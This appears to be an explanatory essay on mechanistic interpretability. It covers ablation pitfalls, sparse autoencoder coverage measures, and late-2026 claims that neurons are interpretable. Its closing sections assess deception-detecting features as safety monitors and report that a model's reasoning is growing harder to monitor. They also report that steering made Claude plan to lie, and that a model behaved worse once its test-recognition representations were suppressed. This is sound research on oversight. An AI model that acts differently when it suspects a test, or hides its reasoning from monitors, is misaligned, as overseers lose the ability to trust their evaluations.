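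Gong and colleagues describe such backups as dormant until the main heads fail, but there is another possibility. Suppose part a adds 1 to the output, and removing it lowers the output by only 0.4 because a later part, b, now adds 0.6 more than before. Two different arrangements would produce this result:

| | b's contribution with a present | b's contribution without a |
|---|---|---|
| b is a backup | 0 | 0.6 |
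| b is a counterweight | −0.6 | 0 |

If b is a counterweight, it always acts against a, and ablating a only takes away what b was offsetting. The ablation alone doesn't show whether b is a counterweight, so a researcher has to measure b in the intact model to find out.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes mostly from counterweights. They studied four models that judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps, rather than deleting the neurons, from the value on one statement towards the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They measured how 81 later parts of the models responded.

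For 68 of the 81 parts, the contribution changed roughly linearly as the signal weakened, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two others with a median error of 9 percent of each part's range. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 to the correct answer in the intact model, so it already counted against that answer before the intervention. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

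The straight lines rule out a backup that switches on only when the signal falls below some threshold, but not one that contributes 0.6 × (1 − a), which would also respond in a straight line. The negative contributions in the intact models are therefore better evidence for counterweights. The main experiments cover only one task, and the researchers chose the later parts because their directions promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Counterweights probably explain much of the self-repair in these cases, but other tasks may differ.

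Whichever explanation is right, the fall of 0.4 in the example correctly measures how much the output changes when a is removed, but it underestimates what a itself adds.

### Choosing a replacement value

A researcher ablates a feature by setting its activation to a chosen value, and the result can depend on that choice. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on every input and adds twice its activation to an output score. Zero ablation lowers the score by 10, which makes the feature look important, but mean ablation replaces 5 with 5, so the score stays the same and the feature looks irrelevant.

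*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example, the later layers depend on the constant 5, but the feature carries no information about the input.

Zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results for many SAE features. A feature with an activation of 8 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.008, so replacing its activation with the mean is almost the same as setting it to zero. The difference is largest for features that are active on nearly every token, and for heads and neurons, whose mean output can be far from zero.

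Setting a neuron to zero can also be a poor way to remove a signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, so the signal is a distance of 1 above or below the midpoint of 5. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it 5 below the midpoint, which amounts to a "false" signal five times the normal size. This reverses the signal on true statements and strengthens it on false ones. Ahmad and colleagues therefore treat every ablation as a dose. Setting the neuron to its average is better on the whole, but the midpoint for a given pair of statements may differ from that average, and the error matters most when the pair's two activations are close together.

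The choice made a large difference in an experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 and found a feature that activates when a word or phrase appears for the second time. To find out which attention head drives this feature, they ablated the heads in that layer one at a time and measured the change in the feature's activation.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
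| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 looked like the feature's driver. With mean ablation, head 2 had the largest effect, but removing it made the feature more active, and no head looked like a driver. The feature may depend on head 3's average output but not on how that output varies with the text. Backup heads could also have hidden an effect in the mean ablations. The experiment covers only one layer of one model. For another feature, the two methods gave similar results, with activation falling by about 30 percent when the researcher ablated head 6.

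Ablation can use replacement values other than zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls "an arbitrary value to the model." The paper lists several alternatives, including optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Because no other constant would do better, any remaining damage must come from losing the variation in the activation.

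### Adding back the reconstruction error

An SAE gives only an approximation x̂ of the vector x. If a researcher removes a feature from x̂ and feeds the result to the next layer, the model loses the reconstruction error along with the feature.

In the worked example at the start, x was (3, 5, 0.5), x̂ was (3, 4, 0) and the error was (0, 1, 0.5). Feature 2 was inactive, so ablating it should do nothing. But replacing x with x̂ changes the third number from 0.5 to 0. If a later layer uses that number, the output changes, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the change to feature 2.

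To avoid this, researchers add the error back:

x′ = (x̂ − fᵢ(x)dᵢ) + (x − x̂) = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

The approximation x̂ cancels, leaving the formula for zero ablation given at the start. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use the same idea to test a whole dictionary. To find out whether a task needs what the SAE captured, they replace x̂ with its average but keep the error, then compare the damage with the damage from replacing all of x with its average.

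Keeping the error can make an ablation too weak, because the error may contain some of what the feature stands for. In the example, x extends 5.8 along feature 1's direction, but the feature's activation is only 5. Ablation therefore leaves 0.8 along that direction, about 14 percent of the original amount. If the output doesn't change much, the remaining 0.8 may be enough for the model to produce nearly the same output.

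### States the model never reaches

Ablation and steering can also produce real effects that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(f − 20), where f is a feature's activation, and f never exceeds 8 on ordinary text, so the neuron always outputs 0 there. If a researcher steers f to 40, the neuron outputs 20, and the model's output may change completely through a connection that it never normally uses. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses a feature, especially at values as extreme as those in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

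An intervention can mislead even when it only copies values from a real run. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input but replaces some of its activity with activity from a run on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and computes the output as 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The output therefore equals x, and the information travels through h₃. Suppose the network runs on the input 1, with activity patched in from a run on the input 5.

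| What the researcher patches | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the direction between h₁ and h₂ works as well as patching h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ carries information to the output. The value of h₁ differs between the two runs, but the output doesn't depend on it. The output would respond to a change in h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The patch adds half of the difference in h₁ to h₂, which gives h₂ a value that no real input produces.

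A similar result appears in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing between two names. A single direction in one MLP layer was trained so that patching it would push the model towards the wrong name. Patching this direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, while patching the entire layer increased the preference by 8 percent. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights cancel reduced the effect from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test reduced the effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

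Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that seem perfectly good. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The objection has some merit for the tiny network, where Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden coordinates would give the "illusory" direction the role of h₃. Which direction counts as real is therefore partly arbitrary. The distinction between real and illusory directions is more meaningful in GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

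Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?* for why part of a layer's activity can seem to do more than all of it. They prove that if researchers split a vector into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one part moves the output by +3 and the rest moves it by −2, the whole moves it by +1. A method that selects for the largest effect will pick out the +3 part, even though the model always combines it with the other part.

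On a film-review task, a direction trained in the usual way at a point just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, and the trained directions came close to that effect across fourteen models. So the excess effect came mostly from the objective, and a larger effect was not better evidence that the direction represented the concept. A similar problem may arise whenever a search can choose among many directions, as when nearly random SAEs passed an editing test.

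These problems also affect attempts to locate facts in a model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) mentions earlier work in which patching seemed to locate a fact in a particular layer, but this did not predict the best layer for editing it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the fact is not stored there.

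### When activation and sensitivity vary together

Researchers usually average an ablation's effect over many inputs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this average effect can differ in size, and even in sign, from what the feature's average activation suggests.

As before, ablating a feature with activation a on a single input changes the output by about −a × g, where g is the gradient. Let ā and ḡ be the averages of a and g over all inputs. Each input's activation is ā plus a deviation, and its gradient is ḡ plus a deviation. Multiplying the two gives four products. The two that contain only one deviation average to zero, because deviations from an average always do. This leaves

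average effect ≈ −ā × ḡ − cov(a, g)

where the covariance, cov(a, g), is the average of (a − ā) × (g − ḡ). It is positive if the feature tends to be more active where the output is more sensitive to it, and negative if it tends to be more active where the sensitivity is lower. Guo and colleagues call −ā × ḡ the mean-activation term, M, and −cov(a, g) the covariance term, C. If a feature is active at several tokens, each term is a sum over those tokens.

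Here is a small example with two inputs:

| | Activation | Gradient | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 4 | −1 | +4 |
| Input B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | +2 |

Based on the average activation and the average gradient, ablation should lower the output by 2 (M = −2). But the feature is active only on the input where it pushes the output down, which adds 4 to the effect of ablation (C = +4), so ablation actually raises the output by 2.

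The covariance term can be especially large for features that are rarely active. C/M equals the correlation between activation and gradient, multiplied by the ratio of standard deviation to average for each of the two. If a feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, always at the same strength, the standard deviation of its activation is about ten times the average. If the gradient's standard deviation equals its average, a correlation of only 0.2 then makes C twice as large as M.

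Guo and colleagues measured both terms for features that a statistical test had linked to the model's answers on tasks such as naming a country's capital.

| Model | Pairs of a feature and a task | C larger than M | C reverses the sign of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 39% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 17% | 4% |

These shares are uncertain because the researchers estimated the terms from small groups of prompts. In the Gemma models, C was clearly different from zero for only about one in eight pairs. The shares also depend on how researchers choose the features. When Guo and colleagues instead chose the features whose activity had the steepest linear relationship with the answer, C was larger than M for only 3 or 4 percent of pairs in the Gemma models.

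The formula is also an approximation for small changes. If the output is x²/4 and x is 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, M and C are both −0.5. The formula predicts that setting x to zero will lower the output by 1 on average, but the actual average fall is 0.5. In the experiments, though, the prediction from each prompt's own gradient had the right sign for 91 to 97 percent of the ablations that had any effect.

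An actual ablation includes both terms, so the covariance doesn't make its average wrong. But it is a mistake to explain that average by how active the feature usually is, or to assume that it will hold for other inputs. The covariance can differ on another set of inputs, which may change the sign of the average effect. An average near zero also doesn't show that the feature does nothing, because M and C may cancel.

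### Checks before accepting a result

To detect redundancy and self-repair, researchers need to remove several parts together. They can't try every combination, because even 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads they already believe are important. They ablate each of the remaining heads twice, once with the set in place and once with it removed, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the set is removed.

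In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method is practical, but it works only if researchers already know which heads to remove.

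Testing several replacement values takes little work, and the conclusion often stays the same. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 Small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared 24 groups of components by setting them to zero, setting them to their average, or swapping in values from another input. The first MLP layer ranked first with all three methods, although the effect sizes differed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise repeated its main analysis of Qwen2.5-32B with three kinds of ablation. If the methods give conflicting results, as they did for head 3, the researcher should report what each one removed and not simply choose the clearest result.

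Matched controls show whether any similar intervention would produce the same effect, and new inputs show whether the effect appears outside the data used to find it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used both on a copying task. It ranked 144 heads on one set of inputs, then ablated the top five on a separate set and compared the damage with that from two groups of 1,000 matched controls. The top five did far more damage than either group (p = 0.001, about the lowest value that 1,000 controls allow). The ranking was also stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two sets of inputs. The paper measured the log-probability of the correct token because accuracy can miss a change. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 99 to 60 percent, the model still gives that answer.

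The same paper found a simpler source of error in the code that performs the ablation. An attention layer's output already mixes the outputs of all its heads, so setting part of it to zero to switch off one head removes a bit of every head instead. The effects measured this way had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A researcher can catch this mistake by checking, before running the experiment, that the intervention changes the output of the intended head and no other head in that layer.

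## How much of a model the labelled features explain

An ablation that passes all of these checks establishes something about one feature. But researchers also make claims about whole models, such as that a dictionary explains most of a layer's activity or that most neurons have one clear role. These claims are usually percentages, which, like ENCODE's 80 percent, mean little until we know what the researchers counted, out of what total, and with what threshold.

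### Five kinds of coverage

At least five different measures can pass for the share of a model that researchers have explained.

| Measure | What researchers count | Out of what total | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled features | Features whose labels pass a test | Features in the dictionary | Usually activation |
| Variance explained | Variation in activity that the SAE reproduces | All variation at one place in the model | Activation |
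| Loss recovered | Predictive performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activity | Performance lost by setting the activity to zero | Intervention on the whole dictionary |
| Concepts covered | Concepts that have a feature | A list of concepts that researchers chose | Activation |
| Behaviour traced | Prompts where researchers can explain the output and confirm the explanation by intervening | The prompts they tried | Intervention on particular features |

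The share of features with labels depends on whether researchers count dead features. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65 percent of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live features. If 70 percent of those had good labels (a made-up figure), researchers could report good labels for 70 percent of live features or for about 25 percent of the whole dictionary.

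A larger dictionary can also have more features without covering anything new. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones.

Variance explained avoids this problem because it measures the model's activity rather than the number of dictionary entries. It was at least 65 percent for the three Sonnet dictionaries. But it gives most weight to the directions that vary most, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose a layer's activity has a variance of 99 along a direction that later layers do not use and a variance of 1 along a direction that determines the model's answer. A dictionary that captures only the first direction explains 99 percent of the variance but misses the direction that determines the answer.

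### What it means to recover 98 percent of the loss

Loss recovered takes the output into account. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and log is the natural logarithm. Researchers run the model with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the real vector x at one layer, and compute

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

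Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2, and the loss with the layer's activity set to zero is 12.0. The SAE then recovers (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98 percent of the loss.

That figure is high mainly because setting a layer's whole residual stream to zero is so destructive. A model that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5, so the zeroed model in this example does worse than blind guessing. A more demanding baseline gives a lower percentage for the same SAE (the losses are again invented):

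| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model with activity set to zero | 12.0 | 98% |
| Predicting from the frequency of each token | 7.0 | 96% |
| A small language model | 3.0 | 80% |

The 0.2 increase in loss is also larger than it looks. Because loss is logarithmic, the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token falls by about 18 percent. Developers also have to use much more computation for each small reduction in loss. If loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used in training, a model with a loss of 2.2 would correspond to one trained with only (2.0/2.2)²⁰, or about 15 percent, of the computation used for a model with a loss of 2.0.

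In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI inserted the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. They estimated that the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's computation.

A comparison with a smaller model's loss is easier to interpret than a percentage of loss recovered, but two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted may keep knowledge that the smaller model never learned, and fail on text that the smaller model handles well. The comparison also covers a replacement at only one layer. An explanation of the whole model would have to cover every layer, and the errors could build up from one layer to the next.

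### What the reconstruction leaves out

The missing part would be less of a concern if it were random noise, or if larger dictionaries were gradually removing it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both ideas on public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a single matrix B that predicts the reconstruction error from the original vector, which splits the error into two parts:

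x − x̂ = Bx + n

Here Bx is the part of the error that a linear formula can predict, and n is the rest, called nonlinear error. The formula was fitted on 150,000 vectors and tested on another 97,000. It typically explained about half of the variance in the error, but this ranged from 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. The length of the error was even easier to predict.

So the error isn't random noise. Shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to make vectors too short, can explain at most part of it. The reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the originals, but if shrinkage were the only cause, the error would point in the same direction as x. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x.

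Larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error. But in the middle layers that the researchers studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. Suppose an SAE explains 75 percent of the variance and each part of the error accounts for 12.5 percent. If the nonlinear part never shrinks, a larger dictionary with the same sparsity can't explain more than 87.5 percent. This limit is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the nonlinear part shrank a little.

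Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the linear part, and its labels scored about 5 percentage points lower. These differences are modest, and the nonlinear part still affects the output, since both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

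Small and large SAEs also tend to reconstruct the same text badly, so average coverage can hide passages where every available SAE does poorly.

How harmful these errors appear depends on what they are compared with, as it did with randomised genomes. Engels and colleagues recount an earlier finding that SAE errors raise the loss more than random errors of the same length. Later researchers used more realistic random errors, which pointed along the difference between two vectors from the model, and found that SAE errors did not raise the loss more than these did.

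### Known concepts without a feature

Another way to test coverage is to pick something the model clearly knows and look for the matching feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. In their largest dictionary, however, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature from the text that activates it, and a person judged whether the concept, or part of it, was the most important thing in any description. The 60 percent is therefore based only on activation. It could be too low, because a borough's feature might have ranked sixth. It could also be too high as a measure of function, because nobody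 checked that each feature affects what Claude writes about its borough.

Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

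The reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a person searching the labels for "New York City" would find nothing, and neither would a monitor set up to detect a feature with that label.

### Behaviour that researchers have traced

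The most demanding measure is how often researchers can explain what a model did on a particular prompt and confirm the explanation by intervening. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives a figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. The features come from a network similar to an SAE, trained to imitate what the MLP layers compute. The researchers then suppressed or strengthened features in the original model to see if the output changed as the graph predicted.

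"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they chose the prompts rather than sampling at random from what people ask Claude. The paper also says that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the graphs for that quarter of prompts each covered half of the relevant computation, they would cover an eighth of the computation on all the prompts tried.

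Still, the figure is unusually informative, because researchers who publish striking cases often don't say how many others they looked at. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) documented this habit among people who interpret machine-learning models of genes and proteins. They had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers and checked 100 of the results by hand. Most papers reported one to three cases where an interpretation matched known biology, and typically didn't say whether the researchers had examined others. In 86 percent of the studies, researchers used only one interpretation method.

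Five methods were then run on models that predict where transcription factors bind, using sites that experiments had confirmed. For two of the five factors, the methods almost always pointed to the wrong stretch of DNA, but individual examples that looked convincing were still easy to find. A few good examples therefore don't show how often a method is right unless we also know how many were checked.

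### The claims about neurons in late 2026

In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that a model's own neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. If they are right, interpretability may not need SAEs, and reconstruction error would no longer be an obstacle, because neurons are parts of the model rather than an approximation of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and had used them to trace circuits.

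The new claims include several percentages that measure quite different things.

| Source | Result | What it counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | About 90% have one main job | Neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) | Mostly activation |
| Tigges and colleagues | Removing the weakest 92.2% raises the loss by 2.9% | Neuron activations on each token | Intervention |
| Tigges and colleagues | Descriptions predict activity with 95% accuracy | Passages, compared with random text | Activation |
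| Tigges and colleagues | Descriptions recover 73% of the damage from ablation | Damage that a simulated neuron could restore | Intervention |
| Shone and Dunlap | About 1% or fewer add two unrelated concepts at once | Sampled cases of a neuron contributing to the output | Estimated effects on output, with interventions |

In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on the auditor's judgement about how many weak activations to include and what counts as one thing. For example, the strong activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* concern the ship, while its weak ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples limited to strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons looked coherent.

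A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't show that neurons themselves have become more interpretable. Some of the rise probably comes from correcting bad measurements. One tool used only the preceding text as context, so it listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, which was often detecting that "boat" came next.

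Even if the 90 percent figure is accurate, it is a share of neurons, not of the model's behaviour. Suppose that 90 of 100 neurons have one job each and an effect of 0.5 on the output, while the other 10 are messy and have an effect of 5.5 each. The 90 neurons would then account for 45 of the 100 units of effect. Nothing suggests that the effects of real neurons are this uneven, but the percentage doesn't rule it out. Cammarata also advises against relying on the percentage, and describes a single cleanliness score as a rough guide.

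**Removing weak activations.** The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues has stronger evidence about effects. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. When they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of the influence therefore came from a small number of strong activations, which are also the ones that labels describe best.

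inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that this model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and that the experiment left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons and not 7.8 percent. If researchers instead rank all the neurons together, the model needs about 12 percent to stay within the same rise in loss.

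The reply also tested 22 other open models with the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher who wants to explain one prediction therefore has about twenty times as many neurons to account for in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the falling share makes larger models look simpler.

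A rise of 2.9 percent also isn't negligible. By the illustrative scaling rule above, it would be equivalent to training the model with a little over half the computation. The experiment also tests which activations matter, not whether descriptions of them are correct.

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons by giving them to a judge model, which predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This is a detection test like those used for SAE labels, and comparing against random text makes it fairly easy. The description "French cooking" would separate recipes for coq au vin from random web pages even if the neuron responded to all cooking.

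The simulation test is more convincing because it connects the description to the model's output, so a label that merely sounded right would not pass it. The researchers ablated a neuron, then replaced its activity with values predicted from the description alone. Where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could remove 0.008 of that, the simulation based on the description would remove about 0.0058. But a good result for a single neuron doesn't show how well the model would work if descriptions replaced all of its neurons together, because their errors could add up.

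Shone and Dunlap started from what a neuron contributes to the output, which they read with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's later output, and averages this sensitivity over many positions in text to get one formula per layer. They then checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

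The 1 percent figure refers to adding two unrelated concepts at once. The neuron that adds "John" in text about either a password tool or a Gospel adds only one concept each time. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier observation that many neurons activate on unrelated text.

The lens is an approximation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy values from some positions corrupt the average, and that an improved version, which mostly discards those positions, better reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent related concepts. A neuron's label can therefore be correct even if changing that neuron alone has little effect.

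Together these studies make a good case that researchers gave up on neurons too early. None of the percentages measures how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain.

### An inactive feature is weak evidence of honesty

Mistaken claims about coverage matter most when developers use features to decide if a model is safe, and demand for this use is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely towards monitoring models and investigating incidents. One reason is that developers may learn less from what models write. According to the system card in which Anthropic reports its safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the written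 reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose a developer watches a feature labelled "deception" while a model writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive. The feature is active on 60 of the deceptive replies and on 198 of the 9,900 honest ones.

| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 198 | 23% |
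| Feature inactive | 40 | 9,702 | 0.4% |

When the feature is inactive, the chance of deception falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, but 40 deceptive replies still go unnoticed. When the feature is active, the reply is still more likely to be honest than deceptive. The feature is therefore useful for choosing which replies to inspect more closely, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a reply is deceptive.

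Real assessments seldom have the numbers in this table. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present, because unbiased examples of an abstract concept are hard to collect. The labelled features can also miss deception because the dictionary has no feature for the relevant kind, a more specific feature has absorbed it, or the information lies in the reconstruction error.

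The model may also represent a lie through features whose labels don't mention lying. When Claude 3 Sonnet falsely agreed to forget a word, strengthening either a feature for internal conflict or one for openness and honesty made it admit the truth. Someone who searched only for labels about lying could have missed both features.

High average coverage doesn't help much with rare failures, since an SAE can fail badly on one token in a million without noticeably raising the average loss. But much of this research was meant to explain unexpected behaviour, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, in a reply to the neuron claims.

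### An active feature is weak evidence of deceit

A model needs to represent deception to summarise a spy novel or explain why it won't help with a scam. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. When they asked Claude ordinary questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", the most active features included one for artificial intelligence escaping human control and one for people who say they are fine when they may not be. They warn that these activations don't imply that Claude has malicious goals. Claude might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

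Steering doesn't settle the matter either, because it can push a feature beyond the strengths it normally reaches. Setting a feature for secrecy to five times its normal maximum made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

*Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features by the standards of several sciences, argues that researchers too rarely check whether a "deception" feature is inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, which resemble deception but don't involve deceiving the reader. The feature's activity on deceptive text is weak support for the label, because the label came from that text. *Case Study* also suggests stating in advance what would count against the label, such as finding that steering doesn't increase deception or that a retrained SAE has no similar feature.

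Researchers learn more from features when they also intervene on them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes tests in which researchers suppressed internal representations related to fake or suspicious situations. In some of these tests, the model then behaved worse. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising a test, which researchers could not have learned just by seeing those representations activate.

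### Comparisons with simpler detectors

Labelled features can also be less useful than methods that don't need a catalogue. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025 by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activity did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE feature did much worse. A probe that combined about 20 SAE features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the first probe on unfamiliar ones.

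The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the variance missing from the reconstruction included relevant information. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though they still considered SAEs useful for some purposes.

Defenders replied that SAEs were being used for the wrong job. Later in 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results mostly involve concepts researchers could already name. If researchers have labelled examples of harmful requests, they can train a probe to find exactly the direction that identifies such requests. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that researchers don't already know to look for.

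The reply is persuasive about discovery, and it fits the case in which a feature for internal conflict turned up unexpectedly. But accepting it means giving up the use of a catalogue that safety assessors would most want, which is to show that a model has no features beyond those listed. Even a tool that is good at finding surprising features can't show this unless researchers know how much it misses.

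Neurons seem to have similar strengths and weaknesses. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and by what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

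The same study tested methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An assessor who relied on the model's wrong answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, just as one who relied on an inactive feature might conclude that a model is honest.

A developer who cites a feature in a safety assessment could address most of these problems by reporting the feature's miss and false-alarm rates on new kinds of text, alongside those of a simple probe. The developer should also report how many features the researchers examined before choosing that one, and what happened when they intervened on it and on matched controls.
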